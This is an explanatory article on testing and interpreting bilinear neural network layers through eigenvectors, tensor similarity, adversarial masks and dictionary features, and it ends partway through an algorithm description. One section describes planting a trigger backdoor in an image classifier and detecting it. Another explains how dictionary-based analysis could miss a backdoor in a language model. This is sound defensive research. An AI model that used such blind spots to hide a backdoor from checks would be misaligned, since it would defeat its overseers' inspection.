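An eigenvector may look like a recognisable picture and still misdescribe a layer's computation, so eigenvectors need tests that they could fail. Researchers have used tasks whose rule they already knew, and have changed a model's weights or input and measured the effect.

### A classifier with a hidden rule

Stephen Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describes a contest he ran in 2023. He sorted the MNIST digits into two classes by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and asked others to work out the rule from the network. The rule compared each image with one particular picture of a 1. Images at a small or large L1 distance from this target went into one class, and images at a medium distance went into the other. (The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute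 differences between pixels.)

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), solved the challenge by studying the network's activations. They found 48 neurons that respond to the target, 31 that respond to its photographic negative, and 121 that do nothing useful. After some trial and error, they found a formula that agrees with the network on 96.2% of images. The formula subtracts a uniform grey from the target, takes the dot product of the result with the image, and checks whether that value lies within a certain range.

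The formula and Casper's rule are nearly the same thing. If a target pixel t is either 0 or 1, and the image has brightness x at that pixel, then

|x − t| = t − 2x·(t − 1/2)

Adding this up over all pixels gives an L1 distance equal to a constant minus 2s. Small and large distances are therefore the values of s on either side of the band. If m is the middle of the band and r is half its width, an image belongs to the first class when

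(s − m)² − r² = s² − 2ms + m² − r²

is positive. A bilinear layer with biases can compute this exactly. The quadratic part, s², is the square of a single weighted sum, so its interaction matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the eigenvector is the target minus grey. If a bilinear layer learns the rule, we know in advance what its decomposition should look like.

Casper's network isn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues couldn't decompose it and trained their own bilinear classifier on the same task. They decomposed the difference between its True and False scores and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest close to zero. The corresponding eigenvector activates strongly on images that resemble either the target or its negative. They report that this eigenvector alone can do the task. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to overfit the training images, and they disappeared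 with stronger regularisation.

The formula may also explain why this classifier needed biases when the other image models did not. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's band runs from −17,305 to −7,762, so its midpoint m is about −12,500. This makes the linear term −2ms important, and the layer can't produce that term without biases.

A trained layer could have spread the rule over many eigenvectors, so this is a real success. It is also about the easiest possible case, because the rule depends on a single direction and there are no overlapping patterns for the eigenvectors to blend. Pearce and colleagues knew the answer before they started, though they emphasise that their method needs neither the dataset nor Casper's hint, both of which the original solvers had used. The hint was a picture of the target, and Casper reports that it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model.

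Casper's contest included a second network, a transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The transformer seemed to interpolate between training examples, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn argued that recovering the labelling rule from it would be impractical. A weight decomposition can only recover a rule that the network has learned.

### Deleting most of the eigenvectors

Truncation tests whether the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues matter. In the 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues kept only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each digit, counting positive and negative ones together. Accuracy fell by roughly one percentage point when they kept about five per digit and by less than one point when they kept ten. The drop shrank exponentially as they kept more.

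The ICLR paper repeats the test on five training runs for each model size and reports that a few eigenvectors per digit are enough to bring the loss in accuracy down to 0.01%, or one of MNIST's 10,000 test images. The first few eigenvectors had similar effects on accuracy in models of all sizes.

Guessing gets 10% of MNIST digits right, and a single matrix with no hidden layer gets about 92.5%, so the bilinear layer adds only the last five or six points. A model truncated to its top eigenvectors that loses less than one point keeps more than four fifths of that gain. The top eigenvectors therefore contain most of what the bilinear layer adds, at least on this dataset.

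Oozeer and colleagues ran a similar test on their maze-solving agent. They decomposed its last bilinear layer, which feeds the scores for the possible moves, once for each move. Each move had one very large positive eigenvalue and many smaller but non-negligible ones. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each move, the agent still solved nearly 100% of its mazes. The algebra guarantees their result for single channels but not this one.

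Still, the success rate is an insensitive measure. The agent also kept solving mazes with its entire final convolutional layer removed, though it took more steps. It failed, reaching the 200-step limit, only when all the convolutions were removed. Counting the extra steps for the move eigenvectors would better measure how much the deleted terms matter.

These deletions do not test the cheese probe, although Oozeer and colleagues present their work as a way to test concept probes causally. They removed eigenvectors for moves and for single channels, but used the eigenvectors they found through the probe only to compare activations in mazes with and without cheese. The position of the cheese also apparently travels mostly along the path that bypasses the bilinear layer. Probes could read it almost perfectly from the output of each residual block, which adds a bilinear convolution's result to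 the block's input. From the convolution's result alone, the F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) was between 0% and 69%.

### Measuring what truncation loses

Accuracy only registers a change when it alters the top-scoring class. The mean squared error for Gaussian inputs measures the change in the score itself, and its formula is easy to derive. For dropped eigenvalues μ_1, μ_2 and so on, the error for an input x is

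μ_1·a_1² + μ_2·a_2² + ...

where a_i is the dot product of x with the dropped eigenvector v_i. If the entries of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, then so are the a_i, because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2. The error therefore has mean μ_1 + μ_2 + ... and variance 2·(μ_1² + μ_2² + ...), and its mean square is the variance plus the square of the mean.

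The same argument applied to all the eigenvalues of Q gives

E[(x^T Q x)²] = 2·||Q||² + (tr Q)²

where ||Q||² is the sum of the squared entries of Q and tr Q, the trace, is the sum of its diagonal entries. These equal the sum of the squared eigenvalues and the sum of the eigenvalues.

For example, suppose we drop ten eigenvalues of size 0.1. The first term is 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2, whatever their signs. If all ten have the same sign, they sum to 1 or −1, and the total is 1.2. If five are positive and five negative, they sum to zero, and the total is 0.2. So the error can differ sixfold even when the plots of eigenvalue sizes are identical.

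For a classifier, it makes sense to apply the formula to differences between class scores, since only these affect the prediction.

Real inputs are not standard Gaussians, and this can matter more than the signs. For Gaussian inputs with mean 0, a term with eigenvalue λ along a direction with variance s² has a mean square of 3·λ²·s⁴. An eigenvalue of 1 along a direction with variance 0.01 therefore gives 0.0003, while an eigenvalue of 0.1 along a direction with variance 4 gives 0.48. The second term contributes 1,600 times more, but truncation would delete it first because its eigenvalue is smaller.

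One remedy is to rescale the inputs so that every direction has variance 1 before computing the eigenvectors. This requires only the covariance of the data, not the full dataset, but the analysis no longer uses the weights alone. The eigenvectors are also no longer perpendicular in the original input space.

The MNIST classifiers trained without noise are an extreme case, because they have large weights on edge pixels that are almost always black. These pixels are prominent in a decomposition of the weights, but a test on ordinary images suggests that they are irrelevant. Both results are correct, since the decomposition describes the weights and the test measures how much the pixels affect the output on ordinary images. The difference becomes important when someone chooses the inputs deliberately.

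### Masks that fool the classifier

Pearce and colleagues altered the input with adversarial masks, which are fixed patterns that can be added to any image to make the classifier output a chosen digit. They computed the masks from the eigenvectors, without training anything or running an image through the model.

Pearce and colleagues took the top ten positive eigenvectors and used the pseudo-inverse to find, for each one, a mask that activates it and none of the other nine. They did this because the eigenvectors' pictures overlap, so adding one picture to the image would also activate other eigenvectors, including some that raise the scores of other digits.

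With two eigenvectors, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.6, 0.8), the mask for v_1 is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with v_1 is 1, and its dot product with v_2 is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Adding v_1 itself would have given a dot product of 0.6 with v_2. Because of this correction, a mask need not look like anything recognizable. In the paper's main example, the eigenvector resembles a 3, but the mask built from it does not.

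The mask's effect depends on the image because the layer squares the dot product. If an image has a dot product of 1 with the eigenvector, adding the mask at strength 2 raises it to 3 and multiplies the contribution by nine. If the image starts at −1, the same mask takes it to 1 and the contribution doesn't change.

For a model trained with noisy images, masks from the top three eigenvectors lowered accuracy significantly more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. They also made the model misclassify more images as the intended digit. Algebraically, a strong enough mask must raise one eigenvector's contribution, but it need not give the intended digit the highest score, so this test could have failed.

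However, the shuffled masks are a weak baseline because shuffling turns a mask into something close to random pixel noise, and training had made the model resistant to such noise. Smooth random patterns of the same strength or a mask made from the average picture of a 3 would be fairer comparisons. The result shows that the eigenvector directions affect predictions, but not that they do so more than other structured patterns would.

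A second experiment is more convincing because the decomposition led to a specific, correct prediction about inputs that the test set hardly covers. For a model trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues built masks from the edge weights alone, changing only pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of the images. These masks also caused misclassifications more often than random baselines did.

### Comparing two networks by their tensors

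The Gaussian formula also provides a way to compare two functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use it in a measure they published in May 2026 and call tensor similarity. For two outputs with symmetric matrices Q and R, the average product of the outputs over standard Gaussian inputs is

⟨Q, R⟩ = 2·tr(QR) + tr(Q)·tr(R)

Setting R equal to Q gives the previous formula. For a layer with several outputs, one adds the products for all of them. Dividing by the square root of ⟨Q, Q⟩·⟨R, R⟩ gives a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. By polarisation, this similarity equals 1 only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

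The calculation uses only the symmetrised tensors, so it does not depend on how the hidden units produce them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues apply the same idea to deeper networks by computing the inner product one layer at a time.

Under this measure, the outputs x1² and x1·x2 have similarity 0. The outputs x1² and x2² use different inputs but have similarity 1/3, because neither is ever negative and so they partly agree on average.

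This effect grows with the number of directions. If two outputs are each the sum of a hundred squares, and the directions in one are perpendicular to those in the other, the first term of ⟨Q, R⟩ is zero but the second is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Since ⟨Q, Q⟩ and ⟨R, R⟩ are 10,200 each, the similarity is 0.98. This is correct for the outputs, which both stay fairly close to 100 for most Gaussian inputs, but it would be misleading as a comparison of mechanisms. Subtracting each output's average first removes the second term and gives a similarity of 0, so it seems sensible to compute both versions.

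### A forgotten digit and a planted backdoor

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure on images of house numbers (SVHN), using classifiers with one bilinear layer, 256 hidden units and no biases. In the forgetting experiment, the matrices for 9 tracked the removal and return of that digit in the training data. The pattern was much fainter in a standard comparison of the models' outputs and in a direct comparison of their weight matrices.

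A second version of the test used another model, with a different random seed and a different subset of the data. This model was trained on the digits 0 to 8, then on all ten, and its earlier tensor was subtracted from its later one. The difference, which represents what changed in the model so that it could recognise 9, was then compared with each checkpoint of the first model. The similarity fell when the first model lost 9 and recovered when 9 returned, and both changes were mostly in the output for 9. This test is harder than one within a single training run because the two models started from different weights, but it involves only one pair of models.

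The backdoor experiment tested whether the measure detects a change that ordinary testing misses. The planted trigger, a black diamond in the upper right corner of the image, made the model output 9 on 96% of attempts, while accuracy stayed at 85% on clean training images and 81% on clean test images.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues saved checkpoints before and after the change and computed how similar each pair was. They defined Δ as the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change minus the average between checkpoints on opposite sides, so a larger Δ means a sharper change.

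| What they compared | Δ | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | Clean images |
| Weight matrices directly | 0.15 | None |
| Tensors, all outputs | 0.24 | None |
| Tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 | None |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 | Images with the trigger |

The comparison of outputs gives the clearest signal if one already knows the trigger, and almost none otherwise.

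Comparing the weights directly worked better than one might expect. The main weakness of this method is that hidden units can be in a different order in each model, but this hardly matters here because all the checkpoints come from one training run. The method would probably fail between separately trained models.

This experiment can check a model for backdoors only if a checkpoint from before the attack is available. Any further training also changes the tensor to some extent, so the natural control is a model that continues training from that checkpoint for just as long on clean images. Without that control, it is hard to say how large a Δ suggests a backdoor.

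Tensor similarity also doesn't show what the trigger looks like, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting a change more thoroughly than tracing it to its cause. The difference between two interaction matrices is also symmetric, so one could apply the eigenvector method to the difference for the output for 9 and check whether a top eigenvector contains the known trigger, a diamond in the upper right corner.

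### Modular addition and inputs that never occur

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face. With 113 positions, for instance, 100 + 20 gives 7. Small transformers trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and only much later become accurate on new ones, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Earlier interpretability work had established that such a network ends up representing the numbers a and b as angles and combining them with the identity

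cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

for a few frequencies w. The right-hand side contains only products of something that depends on a with something that depends on b, which is what a bilinear layer computes.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The layer reached full accuracy on the training pairs almost immediately, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs later jumped from chance to perfect. The tensor similarities between checkpoints fell into three blocks, for the initial weights, the memorised solution and the final solution. The similarities also showed that the layer kept changing after the jump in accuracy. The frequencies in its weights, which give an independent view of the algorithm, settled only near the end of training.

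The agreement with the frequencies is good evidence that the measure follows the algorithm. But the inputs are far from Gaussian. The layer has 226 inputs, one for each value of each number, and in every example exactly two of them are 1 and the rest are 0. Two values of the same number never occur together, so of the 25,651 distinct products of two inputs, counting squares, 12,656 are always zero on real examples. Tensor similarity still counts the weights on those products. If weight decay slowly shrinks them, the similarity changes even though the layer's answers do not, so part of the continuing change may have nothing to do with modular addition.

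Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a smaller problem to test how much the Gaussian assumption matters. They trained bilinear layers to find the position of the second-highest of four numbers, drawing the numbers from nine distributions, with five random seeds for each. They compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' outputs on real examples. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions, including one with correlated inputs and one in which most inputs were zero.

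On six of the distributions, the layers were right about half the time or less. These distributions are symmetric around zero, and a layer without biases gives the same answer for x and −x. The high correlations on these distributions show that the measure tracks what a layer computes even when the layer is bad at its task.

In the ninth distribution, the last number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. A last number of −10 is almost never the second highest, so the models learn never to choose its position. Many of the weights stop affecting the answer, but they still count towards tensor similarity.

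## Measurements on language models with bilinear layers

An eigenvector from an image classifier can be viewed as a picture, but one from a language model is a list of several hundred numbers that has no visual form, so researchers have to describe it using directions that already have a meaning. In a one-layer model, these directions can be the token embeddings. For deeper models, researchers need a dictionary of features learned from text.

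### Word patterns in a one-layer model

For their 2024 workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and lacks the normalisation step that rescales vectors before each layer in most transformers. The input to its bilinear layer is therefore the current token's embedding plus the outputs of the attention heads, which is the case Sharkey had expanded algebraically.

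Let Q_C be the interaction matrix for u_C, the unembedding direction of a possible next token C. If the current token has embedding e, two terms in the score for C depend on that token's embedding alone:

u_C · e + e^T Q_C e

The first term is the direct path, and the second comes from the bilinear layer. Computing the sum for every pair of tokens shows which tokens the model predicts after each token, without running the model on any text. For "girl", the ten most likely next tokens include "named", "who" and "nodded", and the ten most likely preceding tokens include "little", "young" and "poor".

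Patterns with a gap work similarly. Suppose an attention head moves information from an earlier token A to the current token B. The head multiplies A's embedding by a fixed matrix M, so the pair adds

2·(M e_A)^T Q_C e_B

to the score for C, times the amount of attention that the head pays to A. Pearce and colleagues ranked these weights with a quotation mark as C. For one head, 99 of the top 100 paired a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or colon. This is a real rule for opening a quotation, and they found it without a dictionary or any sample text. It is also an easy rule to find, because quotation marks in these stories only ever surround speech.

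Some token pairs had high weights that made no sense. Pearce and colleagues suggest noise or the low rank of the interaction matrices as possible causes. The model has 1,024 dimensions for 4,096 embeddings, so the embeddings can't all be perpendicular, and a weight that is useful for one pair also affects other pairs.

The strongest negative eigenvector for "swim" responds to words related to swimming, so it lowers the score for "swim" where one would expect the word. Other output tokens had similar eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues guess that these eigenvectors cancel cruder predictions from the attention heads and so leave more room for the bilinear layer's predictions. A simple test would be to delete such an eigenvector and check whether the model then predicts "swim" too often.

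### From tokens to dictionary features

By the fourth layer of a deeper model, the vector at each position combines the outputs of all earlier layers, so token embeddings no longer describe it well. For such layers, Pearce and colleagues train one sparse autoencoder on the inputs and another on the outputs, then rewrite B in terms of the two dictionaries.

The input autoencoder approximates x as z_1·f_1 + z_2·f_2 + ..., where f_b is the direction of input feature b and z_b is its strength, which is zero for most features. The output autoencoder measures output feature a with an encoder direction e_a. Substituting both into the formula for the layer gives

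T_abc = sum over i, j and k of e_ai · B_ijk · f_bj · f_ck

strength of feature a ≈ sum over b and c of T_abc · z_b · z_c

before the autoencoder sets weak values to zero. If Q_a is the interaction matrix for e_a, then T_abc is just f_b^T Q_a f_c. So the rewriting takes the interaction matrix from the eigenvector method and evaluates it on pairs of input features.

Suppose the output is x1·x2 and the input features are f_1 = (1, 0) and f_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The interaction is 0 for feature 1 with itself, 0.48 for feature 2 with itself, and 0.4 between the two. If both are active with strength 1, the formula gives 0 + 0.48 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.28. The input is then (1.6, 0.8), and its entries also multiply to 1.28.

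The main story model in the ICLR paper has six layers, 512 dimensions and about 33 million parameters. Each dictionary has 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at a time. For one output feature, T contains about 2.1 million distinct pairs of input features, but at most 465 of them contribute on any given token, so it is practical to explain a single activation. Listing all the entries of T is less practical, since it has 64 times as many distinct entries as B.

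### How data comes back in

T is calculated from the weights, but its rows and columns come from data. Pearce and colleagues trained each autoencoder on activations from about 150 million tokens. If none of that text triggers a planted backdoor, the dictionaries are unlikely to have a feature for it. Without that feature, the backdoor would still be in B, but no row or column of T would be labelled with it. Pearce and colleagues list this dependence on a dataset as a limitation of their method.

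The autoencoder's reconstruction error matters too. If x is the reconstruction x' plus a remainder r, the output along e_a is

x'^T Q_a x' + 2·x'^T Q_a r + r^T Q_a r

and T accounts only for the first term. One of their better output autoencoders had a normalised squared error of 0.15. With the same error on the input side, r would be about 39% as long as x, which is long enough for the middle term to matter. The eigenvector method avoids this problem because it uses the actual x and needs only the output dictionary.

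Even a perfect dictionary would leave some misleading weights. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, explains that features must pass through a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. The weights between features are therefore also in superposition, and some of them are only interference. For example, suppose an output depends only on the product of two perpendicular features. A third feature that has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the first and 0 with the second will appear to interact with the second at a tenth of the true strength. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so T contains many small entries of this kind. Checking which pairs of features are ever active together would help filter them out, but that again requires data.

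### A circuit for "not"

Pearce and colleagues used this approach to describe one small circuit in the six-layer story model. They say they cherry-picked the circuit, so it shows what the method can find in a good case.

The circuit computes two output features in layer 4, both active on words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not-good" feature raises the scores of positive words such as "good", "safe" and "nice", as in a story where a mother tells her daughter to stay off a ladder because it is not safe. The "not-bad" feature raises the scores of negative words such as "hurt", as in a story about a friendly bee that would not hurt anyone.

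The output directions of the "not-good" and "not-bad" features have a cosine similarity of −0.975, so they are nearly opposite ends of a single axis. The dictionary needs two features for this axis because feature strengths can't be negative. If the encoder directions are also nearly opposite, the interaction matrix of one feature is nearly the negative of the other's. The two matrices then have almost the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of opposite sign, so an analysis of "not-good" covers most of "not-bad".

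Pearce and colleagues looked at the 15 strongest interactions for the output feature "not-good". Input features that favour negative words have strong positive interactions with negation features, while both kinds interact very little with themselves. This works like a logical AND, since the output feature needs both a negative context and a negation word. One input feature that favours positive words interacts with negation in the opposite direction.

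The two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, account for this pattern. Let p and n be an input feature's dot products with the top positive and the top negative eigenvector. These two eigenvectors contribute

0.62·p_b·p_c − 0.66·n_b·n_c

to the interaction between features b and c. For illustration, put the negation feature at p = 0.4 and n = 0.4, the negative-word feature at 0.4 and −0.4, and the positive-word feature at −0.4 and 0.4:

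| Pair of input features | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Negation with itself | −0.006 |
| Negative words with itself | −0.006 |
| Negation with negative words | 0.205 |
| Negation with positive words | −0.205 |

When only one of the first two features is active, it activates both eigenvectors about equally, and the eigenvectors' contributions cancel. When both features are active with strength 1, their values of n cancel, so only the positive eigenvector is activated and the output is about 0.4.

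Two further directions that don't come from an autoencoder support this interpretation: the difference between the unembeddings of "bad" and "good", and the layer's input when the text is the single word "not". Each lines up with the matching group of input features in the plane of the two eigenvectors, so the groups aren't just an artifact of the autoencoder's dictionary.

The eigenvectors also group features that the dictionary separates. The contributing input features have labels such as "dangerous actions", "crashing and breaking" and "nervous / worried", which all suggest something bad is happening. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, their web summary of the work, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues write that finding such common structure partly resolves feature splitting, in which an autoencoder spreads one concept over several dictionary entries. The list also includes a feature for body parts,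 perhaps because body parts tend to get hurt in children's stories, or perhaps because of interference.

An approximation from the two eigenvectors correlates with the actual strength of the "not-good" feature at 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where the feature is active. It therefore explains 44% of the variance overall and 58% on active tokens, which makes the circuit a good but far from complete summary of the feature.

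The spread of the interactions gives a rough idea of how much weight lies outside the circuit. Pearce and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.004 for interactions between different input features. If these features pointed in random directions, the squared eigenvalues of the interaction matrix would add up to about 4.2. The two outliers contribute 0.8 of this, so around four fifths of the squared weight is elsewhere. The pair still stands out clearly, because a random matrix with the same total would have a largest eigenvalue of about 0.18.

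The evidence for this circuit is a correlation and weights that make sense. A direct test would be to delete the two eigenvectors and check whether the model still favours "safe" over "dangerous" after "not" in a story about a dangerous ladder.

### How many eigenvectors a typical feature needs

To find out whether other features are as simple, Pearce and colleagues studied three bilinear transformers, the story model and two models trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text. One of the web-text models has 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 335 million. In each model they took a layer about two thirds of the way through, approximated every output feature from its top eigenvectors, and calculated the correlation between the approximation and the feature's actual strength.

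The average correlation was around 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily as more were added. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. For nine randomly chosen features of the largest model, the two-eigenvector correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75. These correlations are surprisingly high for matrices with hundreds of eigenvectors, so the negation feature is not unusual in being approximately low-rank.

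All these correlations cover only the tokens on which a feature is active. Pearce and colleagues chose this because they wanted to capture large activations, and because noise dominates when the feature is inactive. Another reason correlations are lower on inactive tokens is that the autoencoders keep only the 30 strongest features and set the rest to zero. A feature can therefore have a sizeable x^T Q x and still be inactive because 30 others were stronger, which no approximation based on one feature's interaction matrix can predict.

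But leaving out the inactive tokens also hides false positives. In the illustrative version of the negation circuit, the positive eigenvector alone gives about 0.1 for "not" in a neutral context, where the output should be close to zero. The negative eigenvector cancels that response. When the feature is active, both inputs to the AND are usually present, and the negative eigenvector contributes little. A correlation over active tokens can therefore make one eigenvector look sufficient when the AND needs two.

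Correlation also doesn't measure errors in scale or offset. An approximation that is always half the true value plus a constant has a correlation of 1. A stricter test would be to substitute the approximated features back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become.

### Low rank depends on the dictionary

The result is also sensitive to how long the autoencoder trains. In the comparison of five autoencoders on one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, the mean correlation from two eigenvectors rose with every doubling of the training time:

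| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Loss recovered is a standard measure of how well a model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector. Loss recovered improved by a tenth, while the mean correlation more than tripled.

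The averages combine two groups of features. After short training, some features already had high correlations, many others had low ones, and few were in between. Longer training moved features from the low group to the high one until the gap between the groups disappeared. Pearce and colleagues interpret this as a hidden transition near the end of training.

Whether language model features are low-rank therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the layer's weights. The optimistic explanation is that the layer computes certain directions in a simple way, and an autoencoder finds them only if it trains for long enough. This explanation fits the data, because nothing in an autoencoder's training rewards low rank. If it is right, the correlation would be a useful test of a dictionary that doesn't rely on people's judgement of what a feature means. Repeating the measurement for random output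 directions would show how much of the correlation is specific to features.

Even the best result in this comparison, 0.59 with two eigenvectors, is below the average of about 0.65 with one in the main experiment. The dictionaries in the comparison are larger, with 16 times as many features as the layer has output dimensions. Pearce and colleagues describe a standard setup with four times as many, which they call quite narrow. Larger dictionaries may need more training, since the mean was still rising when the comparison ended, or their more specialised features may be harder to capture with two eigenvectors. Which explanation is right matters because interpretability researchers often use large dictionaries.

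### Tracking changes in a model trained on The Pile

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues applied tensor similarity, which does not require a dictionary, to a language model as well as to the image classifiers. They trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention on The Pile, a large, varied text dataset. Bilinear attention replaces the softmax with the element-wise product of two attention patterns, so attention also becomes a polynomial that tensor methods can handle.

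Pairwise comparisons of 101 checkpoints from the training run, using either the models' outputs or their weight matrices directly, separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest, whereas tensor similarity divided the run into several phases with sharp transitions. A rough independent check measured how closely the model's predictions matched the statistics of short word sequences, and this match kept changing through most of training.

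This supports the claim that the model continues to reorganise after other measures have levelled off. Unlike in the backdoor experiment, nobody knows the right answer here, and the measure doesn't show what the model learns in each phase.

### Toy languages and the difficulty of whole models

Logan Riggs, a senior researcher on the tensor similarity paper, has been trying to work out complete mechanisms in such models. Earlier in 2026, in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Riggs answered "debatable but I lean yes" to the question of whether these models would allow a network to be fully reverse-engineered. Only about four or five people were then working on the problem full-time.

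One of Riggs's approaches is to train models on toy languages, artificial text whose rules the researcher has written. The answer is therefore known in advance, as it was for Casper's hidden rule. In an early example, "alice" is followed by "sees" 70% of the time, "helps" 20% and "finds" 10%. Four other rules link words up to eight positions apart. In one of them, "beach" and a later "big" together predict "at". Riggs trained a two-layer model with bilinear attention and no MLP layers on this language.

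The word-pair rules were visible in the product of the embedding and unembedding matrices. All four long-distance rules appeared in the attention weights, but two of them had negative entries. Bilinear attention, unlike softmax attention, can be negative, and a negative attention weight multiplied by a negative output weight raises the score. Searching the attention weights only for large positive entries would have missed these two rules. The weights contain all the rules, but finding them requires knowing which matrices to multiply.

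By September 2026, Riggs was less optimistic about how quickly this would work. Reverse-engineering a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks in these models was still very hard, even with the tools of linear algebra, and Riggs could not yet interpret a model the size of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. Riggs still considered these models the easier case, and thought that anyone who fails to interpret them is confused about something fundamental but is at least studying an object that is easy to analyse.

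The 162-million-parameter model in the correlation experiment follows the GPT-2 small architecture, apart from its bilinear MLP layers. Two eigenvectors per feature gave good approximations there, but this can be reconciled with Riggs's experience. A dictionary with four times as many features as dimensions would have 3,072 features per layer, or about 37,000 in the whole model, which means about 74,000 eigenvectors to interpret. At a correlation of 0.75, each pair would account for only 56% of the variance in its feature's strength. The attention heads would need a separate explanation. Because each eigenvector describes a single layer, even the full list would not show how the layers together produce a prediction.

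## Decomposing several bilinear layers together

In a deep model, a layer's eigenvectors describe inputs that are outputs of earlier layers. Substituting one layer into the next is simple algebra, but the number of terms grows very quickly. One bilinear layer computes products of two inputs. A second layer multiplies those products together, giving products of four, and L layers give products of up to 2^L inputs. With 512 inputs, there are 131,328 distinct products of two, about 2.9 billion products of four, and about 1.2 × 10^17 products of eight. The full weight tensor of a three-layer stack of this size is too large to store or inspect.

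### Repeating the eigendecomposition

Pearce and colleagues proposed applying the eigenvector method once per layer, working backwards from the output. The top layer's eigenvectors v_i are directions in the output space of the layer below, so each of them can serve as the output direction u for that layer. With two layers, this gives

output = sum over i of λ_i · ( sum over j of μ_ij · (t_ij · x)² )²

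where t_ij and μ_ij are the lower layer's eigenvectors and eigenvalues for the direction v_i. The formula is exact. It describes a tree whose trunk is the output and whose leaves are the directions t_ij, and two leaves interact only where their branches join.

For example, let the lower layer compute y1 = x1² and y2 = 2·x2², and let the upper layer compute y1·y2. The upper layer's eigenvectors are the sum and difference of y1 and y2, so

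2·x1²·x2² = (x1² + 2·x2²)²/4 − (x1² − 2·x2²)²/4

The tree has four leaves but only two distinct directions, x1 and x2, each of which appears on both branches.

A stack of L layers with d dimensions has up to d^L leaves for each output. The image classifiers in the workshop paper had 300 dimensions, so they have up to 90,000 leaves per digit with two layers and 27 million with three. All the leaves lie in the same 300-dimensional space, so they must overlap heavily. Keeping only the top ten eigenvectors at every branching point reduces the number to 100 for two layers, but six layers still have a million. Pearce and colleagues suggest the method as a theoretical tool for studying how networks without attention build complex features from simple ones. They do not expect it to be useful for very large models or models with attention.

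They tried it on a two-layer MNIST classifier. For most digits, the upper layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue (P) and one prominent negative one (N). Each of these has positive and negative eigenvectors in the lower layer, and for the digit 6 these showed a regular pattern:

| Upper eigenvector | Positive lower eigenvectors | Negative lower eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|
| P, raises the score for 6 | Sharp lines typical of a 6 | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
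| N, lowers the score for 6 | Sharp lines unlike a 6 | Vague shapes like a 6 |

Pearce and colleagues suggest that this arrangement separates real 6s from lookalikes. A lookalike matches the vague 6 shapes under N, which lower the score, but doesn't match the sharp lines under P.

The algebra supports this explanation. Let p be the total of the positive terms under P minus the total of the negative ones, and let n be the same for N. If the two upper eigenvalues have equal size, they contribute p² − n² = (p − n)(p + n), up to a constant factor. The first factor measures how much more the image resembles a 6 than a non-6. The second measures how much sharp lines outweigh vague shapes. The product is positive for a sharp 6 and negative for both a vague 6 and a sharp non-6. It is also positive for a vague non-6, which other eigenvectors would have to correct. Changing the sharpness of a test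 image while keeping its shape would test this explanation directly.

### A tree of repeated tensors

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms and colleagues avoid writing out the growing tree. A bilinear layer multiplies its input by itself, so we can treat it as a tensor that takes two copies of the same vector. Each copy comes from a copy of the layer below, which takes two copies of its own input. A three-layer network therefore unfolds into one copy of the third layer, two of the second and four of the first, with eight copies of the input at the bottom.

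All copies of a layer have the same weights, so one stored tensor per layer is enough. For three layers with 256 dimensions, these tensors have about 50 million entries in total, whereas the full tensor would have about 1.8 × 10^19 for each output. The unfolded network is linear in each copy of the input separately, so tools from linear algebra apply to it.

Without biases, every term of a three-layer network would be a product of exactly eight inputs. Real problems often depend on lower-degree terms, so Dooms and colleagues append the constant 1, which can take the place of some of the eight inputs.

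### Orthogonalise, diagonalise and truncate

Their algorithm, called ODT after its three steps, looks for the important directions at each connection between layers. It adapts hierarchical SVD, a method for tree-shaped tensor networks.

1. Orthogonalise, from the bottom up. Flatten a layer's tensor into a matrix with one row per output, and factor it as R·Q, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. Keep Q as the new layer and multiply R into both inputs of the next layer. The network's output does not change, and all differences in scale end up in the final output matrix.
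2. Diagonalise, from the top down. At each connection, compute a Gram matrix G, which measures how strongly everything above the connection depends on each direction. Its eigenvectors are the new directions for that connection, and its eigenvalues rank them.
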